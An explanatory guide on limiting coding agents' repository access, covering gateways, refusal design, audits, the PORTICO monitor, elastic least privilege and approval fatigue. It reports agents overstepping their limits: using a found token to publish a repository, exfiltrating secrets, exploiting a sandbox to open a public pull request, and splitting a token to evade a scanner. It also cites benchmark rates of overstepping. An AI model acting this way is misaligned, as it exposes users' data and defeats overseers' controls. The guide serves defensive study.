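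According to GitHub Next, the summary of a workflow run shows how many items GitHub's gateway filtered out for each tool and user. A sudden rise could mean that someone is posting untrusted content or that the filter is too strict for the task.

In the footer session, the developer sees the refused request for acme/site-internal and finds that the agent needs the footer's template. She copies the template into the task description so that the agent can use it without access to a second repository.

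### After the run

Once the agent has stopped, the developer or a security team compares three kinds of record with the grant:

- The audit logs of GitHub and other services, for everything that the session's credentials did.
- The destination of every push, including any remote address that the agent added.
- Repositories, forks and gists created since the session began, both in acme's organisation and in the developer's own account.

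This stage can reveal activity that never went through the gateway. Acme's audit log shows one push from the footer session, to the correct repository. But the developer's own account has a new public repository called footer-preview, containing screenshots of the page. The agent had found the classic token in the credential manager and used it directly. The grant didn't allow the agent to create a repository, so creating one was a request outside the grant, and the token is excess reach that the first stage missed.

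She can delete the repository and revoke the token, but she can't recall copies that other people have made. If the screenshots had shown an internal page, detection at this point would have limited the exposure without preventing it.

### What a refusal should contain

GitHub returns a 404 both when a repository's name is misspelt and when the agent isn't allowed to access it, so someone reading the log later can't tell whether the agent was correcting an error or trying to get into a repository outside its grant. The number of 404s is therefore a poor measure of how often agents attempt the latter.

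A gateway can give a clearer response because it has the grant. It can refuse any name outside the grant without asking GitHub whether the repository exists. A useful refusal contains:

- a statement that a rule caused the refusal, rather than a fault
- the name exactly as the agent wrote it
- what the grant does cover
- whether trying again could help, and how to ask for more access
- a reference number for the log entry

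A refusal message could read: "This request was refused by policy. The grant for this task covers acme/site, not acme/site-internal. Using another tool or spelling the name differently does not change this. If you need this repository, stop and ask the user. The reference number is 4821."

The refusal message should have the same form for acme/payroll as for a name nobody has used. *Bounded Agents* (2026) includes in its threat model an attacker who finds the limits of an agent's scope by watching which actions succeed or fail. If the gateway's refusals distinguished real names from invented ones, a planted instruction could make the agent try a list of likely product names and publish the results.

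For the same reason, the refusal should not include the resolved name. If the message about globex/wages mentioned acme/payroll, it would disclose both the private repository and its history. The gateway also shouldn't list its blocking rules, the token's other permissions or repositories outside the grant. It can send the refusal before looking up the identifier for the log, so that the response time doesn't reveal whether a repository exists.

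A clear message may prevent some confusion, but it can't be relied on to stop the agent. In one of Dhuri's runs, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model responded to the first refusals it received by listing the machine's processes, which included the gateway.

### Incidents without an attacker

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports two incidents that the security company NordLayer found with its own monitoring product. In the first, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to get a GitLab token from a configuration file. The file also contained production passwords and credentials for human resources and business intelligence systems. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service.

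A log of file paths would have shown ten permitted reads. Reading the file still gave more access than the task needed, because the file contained several secrets besides the one token required. Storing the GitLab token separately would have removed that extra access.

The assistant then worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, so it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It lacked only one token, and if it had refused to search further, it would have asked the engineer a simple question. It recognised the mistake afterwards and advised replacing the credentials.

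In the second incident, an employee wanted an assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, a documentation service, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block them. The employee then suggested creating an API token, and the assistant confirmed that this worked. The company had restricted access through MCP, but employees could still create credentials for another route. NordLayer sells tools for detecting such behaviour, and two selected cases don't show how common it is.

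OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told the model to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a pull request on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then opened a pull request on the public repository.

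The model chose its destination because the two instructions conflicted, but the sandbox had already blocked that destination. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they met the same restrictions. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries.

In another task, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated them. A scanner detected an authentication token in its first attempt and blocked it. The model then split the token into two pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, stating that this was to avoid the scanner. A check that examines one action at a time can miss such a sequence.

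OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines the whole session. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, though OpenAI gives no counts. It judged the remaining ones to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, an agent logged in to other machines in its user's area without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some belonging to colleagues. For acme, a boundary check should report an attempt to open a colleague's private repository.

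### How often agents exceed their scope

Several experiments in 2026 measured how often agents go beyond what they were asked to do. They used different tasks and counted different things, so readers need the denominators to interpret the percentages.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents vague requests for routine operations, such as deleting an old branch, and separated actions on the wrong target from actions that went too far. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searched for harmless-looking tasks that were likely to make each agent overstep. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on authorised security reviews that they could complete only by breaking the stated rules.

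| Experiment | Runs counted | Share outside the authorised scope |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues: vague requests | All scored runs, from 2,208 prompts for each of five agent and model pairs | 27.0–46.3% |
| The same experiment | Only runs in which the agent acted | 55.8–67.8% |
| Qu and colleagues: fixed harmless tasks | About 7,500 in total, usually 500 for each pair | 0.2–27.7% |
| Qu and colleagues: SNARE | 10,000 in total, 500 for each of 20 pairs | 4.8–57.2%; 19.5% overall |
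| Caldwell and colleagues: no permitted route to the goal | 180 for each of eight models | 13–66% |
| Dhuri: behind a gateway | 90 | 5 attempts (5.6%), all blocked |
| Dhuri: no gateway | 60 | 4 crossings (6.7%) |

The first two rows come from the same runs. The abstract of *Coding Agents Are Guessing* gives the higher range as a share of "runs", but the results show that it excludes runs in which the agent took no action. The lower range is better for estimating how many requests will go wrong.

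Even that range depends heavily on the wording of the prompts, three quarters of which didn't fully identify the target. Among runs in which the agent acted, 9.6% touched the wrong object when the target was fully specified, compared with 75.1% when the description was vaguest. Naming "acme/site" instead of "the site repo" is therefore an easy precaution. Warnings that an action could have wide effects hardly changed the agents' willingness to act. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, so stronger models may behave differently.

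How often the model asked the user for clarification also depended on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action.

The two experiments on overeager behaviour found different harnesses to be safest. With Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands overstepped in 1.1% of runs on the fixed tasks and 42.8% in SNARE. SNARE directs more runs towards tasks that have already caused trouble and adds pressure to the prompts. It also counts any file added or removed outside the expected set, even if the user would have accepted the change. SNARE describes its result as an elicitation rate, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Given the large difference, the low OpenHands figures from the fixed tasks are weak evidence that its design keeps agents in scope.

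The benefit of stating the scope in the prompt also varies. The increase from 0.0% to 17.1% came from Claude Code running GLM-4.6 on 76 hand-picked pairs of tasks. When Qu and colleagues varied the tasks more widely, the effect for the same agent and model fell to 2.6 percentage points.

Caldwell and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for situations where a permitted route exists. Their method also shows why an agent's final result is a poor test of whether it stayed within scope. A program first checked whether the agent had submitted a secret that it could obtain only by breaking the rules. Another model then read the full record of tool calls and found 331 further violations in runs where the agent had not submitted the secret.

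Dhuri tested the newest models in the table, including Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-6.1-sol, with permission prompts off. The agents faced a refused address with a forbidden alternative available, a destructive shortcut, or a planted instruction. The runs without a gateway also included a planted software package. In the 90 runs with the gateway, all five blocked attempts came from the 30 that used OpenCode with DeepSeek. Claude Code and Codex CLI made no attempts in the other 60, though that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Without the gateway, Codex CLI and OpenCode each crossed the boundary twice.

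None of these experiments shows how often agents open the wrong repository during ordinary work. The closest evidence concerns files within a single repository. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks, though it tested older models than Dhuri did.

A better measurement would record separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it stayed within its authorisation, as *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) does. For repositories, it would also need to count all requests, including those that the grant allows.

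### False alarms

An action can look dangerous and still be authorised. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes developers who had turned off approval prompts on machines with credentials for production databases. Two of their agents deleted tables in production. Reviewers found that both were temporary tables, which the developer had recently created and meant to rebuild. An alarm about the deletions would have been false, but an alarm about the agents' excessive access would have been correct, because they could have deleted an important table just as easily.

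Matching text also produces false alarms. Dhuri searched 807 records for signs that an agent had read the hidden tests. The search flagged six records, but the agent had not read the hidden tests in any of them. In three, it had given its own test a similar name. When a person rechecked 50 of the results from Qu and colleagues, they agreed with about three quarters of the automatic findings of overeager behaviour. The errors all came from one type of task, so a single faulty rule can cause most of the errors.

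When boundary crossings are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor catches every crossing. Suppose ten of acme's next 1,000 sessions cross a boundary, and a monitor flags all ten but also flags 5% of the others. It will raise about 60 alarms, about 50 of them false, and people may stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, although many of those approvals may be correct.

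Comparing resolved identifiers with the grant avoids alarms about harmless commands that look suspicious. The team can then prioritize requests that succeeded, changed something or sent private data to a public place. Refused reads may be more useful as a sign that the agent lacks access it needs. In Roy's records, for example, only four of 64 refused commands concerned the files he was protecting. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes also measuring the false denial rate, which is how often a system blocks requests it should allow.

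### Activity outside the logs

An organisation's GitHub logs don't cover repositories in employees' personal accounts, which is why a manufacturer's security team missed screenshots in the PixelLeak case. A team can search for public repositories under employees' usernames, but it may not know every username.

Local reads are harder to detect. If a test script opens /work/payroll/june.csv, GitHub receives no request and the file doesn't change, so comparing files before and after the run won't reveal the read. The salary data may still have gone to the model's maker in the test output. Detecting the read requires the operating system to record which files the agent's processes open, and someone has to collect those records from the laptop.

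SNARE's logs are detailed, but Qu and colleagues warn that they miss some network effects, changes made through a browser or code editor, and direct calls to the operating system. A run with no recorded violation could therefore include any of these.

The logs may also attribute an action to the wrong actor. If the agent uses the developer's login, GitHub records its push under her name, and the security team can't easily separate it from her own work that afternoon. A separate credential for each session lets the team match an action to a grant. This fails if the agent can find her other credentials, as it did in the footer session.

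## Widening and withdrawing access during a task

When the footer agent needed a template from acme/site-internal, the developer copied it into the task description. Copying works for one short file, but not if the agent has to search or change a second repository. In that case, she could grant access to both repositories at the start, keep the agent in acme/site and accept that it may not finish, or grant access to acme/site-internal only for the step that needs it.

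*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compared these options on 37 coding tasks, many of which needed files outside the agent's starting scope. The model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, attempted each task five times.

| Option | In the footer repair | Runs completed | Runs that stayed in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | The agent can use acme/site-internal throughout | 97% | 92% |
| Fixed boundary | The agent stops when it needs the template | 21% | 100% |
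| Temporary access | The agent can use the template until the repair passes its test | 87% | 100% |

The fixed boundary was safe but blocked most of the work. With temporary access, agents could do most of the blocked work, though they still completed fewer runs than with open access.

### How PORTICO grants and withdraws access

Santos-Grueiro calls access that outlasts the reason for it "lingering authority". In June 2026 he presented PORTICO, a monitor that sits between the model and its tools and removes such access. It works from a task contract, a file written before the task begins. The contract lists:

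- the permissions the agent has at the start
- further permissions it may request, and in which phases of the work
- the events that end each further permission
- resources and actions that are always forbidden

To use a file outside its initial permissions, the agent first requests access, naming the file and the operation. PORTICO then looks for a rule in the contract that matches the request and the current phase. If it finds one, it grants access by creating a handle, a reference tied to one task, file, operation and period of validity. The agent then invokes a tool with the handle to use the file. If no rule matches, PORTICO doesn't grant access, whatever reason the model gives.

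When a grant closes, PORTICO removes its handle from the tools it offers the model and refuses any later call that uses that handle. A grant closes only on a trusted event, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself, a phase change reported by the workflow software, or a withdrawal by an authenticated person. If the model writes that a subgoal is complete, PORTICO records the claim but doesn't act on it. The model also can't reopen a closed grant by asking again, because a new grant needs a new trusted event.

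In Santos-Grueiro's main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout parameter to one file and carry it through to another.

| Event | PORTICO's response | What the agent can use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The task starts | Provides the initial permissions | src/api.py, its test file and the test command |
| The agent tries to read notes/packaging.md | Refuses, because the contract forbids it | No change |
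| The agent requests src/serialization.py | Grants access and creates handles | The initial files and src/serialization.py |
| The agent reads and edits that file through the handles | Permits both | No change |
| The tests pass | Closes the grant | Only the initial files and test command |
| The agent tries an old handle | Refuses, because the handle has expired | No change |
| The agent tries the packaging notes again | Refuses | No change |

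An ordinary allowlist could also have excluded the packaging notes, but for the agent to finish, the list would have had to include src/serialization.py for the whole run.

### An illustration with acme/site and acme/payroll

Santos-Grueiro's tasks concern files within one repository. The following illustration applies the scheme to two repositories and is not one of his experiments.

The careers page in the earlier example needs salary ranges from acme/payroll. Finance has put the ranges it approved for publication in a separate file, ranges.csv. The contract lets the agent edit the careers page from the start and read ranges.csv on request. It forbids access to everything else in acme/payroll.

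1. The agent reads an issue in which a stranger asks for june.csv, the payroll file for June. It requests the file, and the monitor refuses because no rule covers it.
2. The agent requests ranges.csv. The monitor matches the rule and creates a handle for reading that file in the repository with identifier 7003.
3. The agent reads the ranges and edits the page.
4. The monitor runs a test that checks whether the page shows every range. The test passes, and the handle expires.
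5. The agent tries to read ranges.csv again to check a figure. The monitor refuses until the developer starts a new step that needs the file.

The last refusal blocks harmless work because access was closed early. The developer could let the grant last until she has reviewed the page, but then there would be more time for a planted instruction to make the agent misuse it.

The handle must also be the only way to reach the file. If the agent's shell can read /work/payroll, the agent can still read the file after the handle closes. The gateway needs a credential for acme/payroll during the third step, and a GitHub installation token lasts an hour, so the gateway must keep the agent from accessing the token and stop using it when the handle closes.

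### What the experiments measured

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro built a comparator that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs, both systems completed the task and stayed in scope. When the agent later tried to reread the file, PORTICO refused every time and the comparator allowed it every time.

He also ran six scripted cases without a live model, in which a program used a write handle once and then tried it again after closure. PORTICO executed 0 of 6 forbidden writes, and the comparator executed 6 of 6. In six further cases, a live model received a planted instruction to reuse an expired handle for a file, Git or network operation. PORTICO again executed 0 of 6, and the comparator 6 of 6.

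These results confirm that closing access works and that it didn't disturb earlier work in those runs. They don't show how often an agent would try to reuse old access unprompted, because the tests were designed to make it try.

Another comparison kept the enforcement the same but showed the model a broader menu of actions it could propose. Over 20 runs of four tasks, the monitor blocked 84 forbidden proposals with the broader menu, up from 67 with the narrower one. Neither version executed a forbidden action. In eight other tasks, however, the broader menu led to fewer blocked proposals, 39 against 48. It is therefore unclear whether hiding unavailable actions makes an agent less likely to attempt them.

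Withdrawing access sometimes prevented legitimate work. In a supplementary set of 42 task-model combinations, PORTICO succeeded in 31, while a version that never withdrew access succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that withdrew access too early or offered no way to renew it, and to models that didn't request a new grant. On 14 tasks in real Python projects, however, Qwen3-Coder completed every task whether or not access was withdrawn.

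### What PORTICO assumes

The contract has to be right because PORTICO enforces any mistakes in it. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately listed an irrelevant note as an allowed extension, PORTICO let the agent read it. The same contracts also supplied the scoring rules in the main experiments, so the absence of violations shows that PORTICO followed them, not that they were well chosen. The contracts were written in advance, and he didn't measure how long writing them takes or whether two people would agree on their contents. In one check, eight templates covered all 70 tasks, which suggests that a team could reuse much of the work for recurring jobs.

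PORTICO also depends on a sound tool catalogue, which maps each call to the resource it uses and the effect it has. Shell commands are as hard to interpret here as in a path check, so PORTICO refuses those it can't classify or requires explicit approval for them. A sandbox still has to limit what a permitted test command can read.

Finally, every call must pass through the monitor. The experiments handled calls one at a time, so closing a handle always took effect before the next call. If several calls run at once, a handle can be closed after the monitor checks it but before the call uses it, just as a folder can change between the check and use of a file path. The monitor therefore has to check the handle again immediately before the call takes effect.

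Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested that gap in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, using coding agents that fixed a bug and published the result. A release service withdrew permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. When the service checked only that the code and target were unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to production in all 12 runs. The code passed its tests, so a measure of task success would not have detected the problem. When the service checked the permission in the same Git transaction as the publication, none of the 12 attempts reached production. In 11 of them, the agent instead published to the fallback named in the instructions, a staging server with its own permission.

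It also helps to tell the agent that its access has changed. In a separate set of 36 runs per model, Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 tasks through an unauthorised action when it received no notice, and none when it did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, notice reduced the number from 25 to 1. Sonnet still completed 22 tasks without authority when it was only offered a tool for checking its access status.

### What withdrawal can't undo

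Closing a handle doesn't remove the file's text from the model's context. PORTICO returns the agent to its initial permissions, which on the careers task include writing to acme/site. If the temporary file had contained individual salaries, the agent could have used those permissions to publish them after the handle was closed.

Copies the agent made of text from the second repository also remain after access is withdrawn. The agent may have saved the text in its notes, committed it to a branch or cloned the repository into its workspace. Deleting the text from the latest version of a file leaves it in Git's history. A program the agent started earlier may still be able to read a file it has open, because operating systems normally check permission when a program opens a file, not at every later read. Changes the agent made to the second repository remain until someone reverses them.

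Anyone who grants temporary read access should therefore assume that the agent keeps whatever it reads. That is why the payroll contract covers only a file of approved ranges. If the agent has to read something more sensitive, a secrecy label can stop it from publishing for the rest of the session, even after the grant ends.

### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) builds a similar restriction into temporary access. Under the October proposal, an agent starts with a few permissions and can temporarily gain more within limits set by the owner. Each addition expires after a set time, for example 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent can never hold certain combinations of permissions, such as access to both untrusted input and sensitive data together with a way to send data out.

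The ceiling counts permissions the agent no longer has. An agent that has read strangers' issues and private payroll data can't write to a public repository in the same session, even after its access to the payroll data expires. A new session avoids this restriction only if it doesn't bring back the same sensitive data.

Below the ceiling, borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is:

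cost = s × Σ(h × w)

The sum covers every permission the agent has borrowed. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises when the agent has made many recent requests. The factor s rises as the session nears a forbidden combination of properties, and equals 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the share of the combination already present. If a combination has three properties, s is 1.5 when the session has one of them and 3 when it has two. The ceiling blocks the third, whatever budget remains.

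The agent can see these costs before it chooses an action. In a simulated build repair, it reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then adds write access for six minutes at about 14 units a minute. It releases both permissions when it finishes, and the total cost is 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units.

In a simulated attack, a planted instruction makes the agent borrow read access to one private repository after another. Each loan uses more of the budget than the last, so the agent has to stop after eight, and the ceiling blocks its attempts to publish. But by then the agent could have read all eight repositories into its context, including files that its owner didn't want to send to the model's maker. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget limits exposure but not harm, because a disclosure can happen in seconds.

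The numbers are illustrative, and it remains an open question whether real agents would respond to such prices. An agent may ignore them, or save its budget by leaving the task unfinished. The expiry rules and the ceiling don't depend on the agent's cooperation, so a team could adopt them with more confidence. They still require accurate labels and a system that controls every credential the agent can use.

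### Boundary Contracts

PORTICO and elastic least privilege both require someone to predict what a task may need. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, tested a way to generate that prediction. In their November pilot study, a separate agent used prepared knowledge about a repository to write a Boundary Contract for each task. The contract gives files one or more of four roles:

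- editable, if the agent may change them
- inspect-only, if it may read them but should leave them unchanged
- required, if the task is expected to involve them
- protected, if this task should not change them

For the footer repair, the agent might be allowed to read the template in acme/site-internal but not change it. The footer's test might be required even though the developer didn't mention it.

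The pilot used 40 maintenance tasks in one company's repository. A Codex-based agent attempted each task once with a contract and once without.

| Measure | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for choosing which files to edit | 0.440 | 0.682 |
| Edits outside the expected files | 56 | 22 |
| Expected edits omitted | 62 | 34 |
| Strictly acceptable patches | 9 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

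The F1 score combines the share of the agent's edits that were expected with the share of expected edits it made. Some of the improvement probably came from the contract pointing the agent to the right files. But in the 21 tasks where both versions edited at least one file in common, unexpected edits fell from 29 to 9.

The contract was only advice to the model, and the harness didn't block an edit that violated it. The study therefore shows that a clearer scope can help an agent work, but not that it can keep the agent within that scope. Eun and colleagues also didn't run the repository's full test suite, and they made only one attempt per condition, so we can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

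Some attempts failed because the contract was too narrow. If a harness enforced such a contract, the agent would have to stop or ask for an extension. Eun and colleagues also consider letting the agent revise the boundary itself and record its reason. That could work if the boundary were only advisory, but it wouldn't protect acme/payroll, for the same reason that Codex had to stop letting the model influence its sandbox.

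### Who should approve wider access

The developer can judge whether the careers page needs salary ranges, but she may not have the authority to let a public-facing agent read payroll data, even if her own token gives her access to the repository. That decision belongs to the people responsible for acme/payroll. They can make it in advance by approving the rule for ranges.csv, and the monitor can then grant matching requests without interrupting anyone. A request outside the rules should go to both the developer and the payroll team.

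Approving requests one by one is unreliable when there are many. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these answers are self-reported, the true level of attention may be lower.

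Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the original request. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than approval at each step or automated review did. Advance rules therefore need care too. A payroll team shouldn't approve a broad one just to avoid later prompts.

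Approval prompts are often poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) modelled approval fatigue and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. The model's fatigue settings were assumptions, but the point applies to acme, where a prompt for every file in acme/site could make the developer less attentive when the agent asks for access to acme/payroll.

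A useful prompt for a second repository would state:

- the exact repository, files and operation
- which task needs them, and when the access ends
- whether the session has read untrusted text
- where the agent can write afterwards

Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation for an access request from facts held by the system that issues the access, because a planted instruction may have shaped the agent's account. They also recommend grouping related requests. In their simulated attack, the owner sees one request for 22 private repositories while the agent is summarizing an issue, which looks much more suspicious than 22 separate prompts.

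The approval must also apply only to what the person saw. In 12 of the 17 product advisories that Santos-Grueiro examined, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In one Claude Code case, the user approved a plugin at a particular commit, but the product used the latest version of a branch with the same name. For a grant to read ranges.csv, the gateway should save the repository's identifiers, the path and the operation, and ask again if any of them differs.

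Repeated approval is weak evidence that access should become permanent. Parkinson and colleagues would have the owner review access that is repeatedly approved, since a permission can be needed often and still be unsafe to leave open. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. They also recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If the payroll team refuses access to june.csv, the harness should record whether the refusal covers only that request or every route to the file, including the local copy in /work/payroll.
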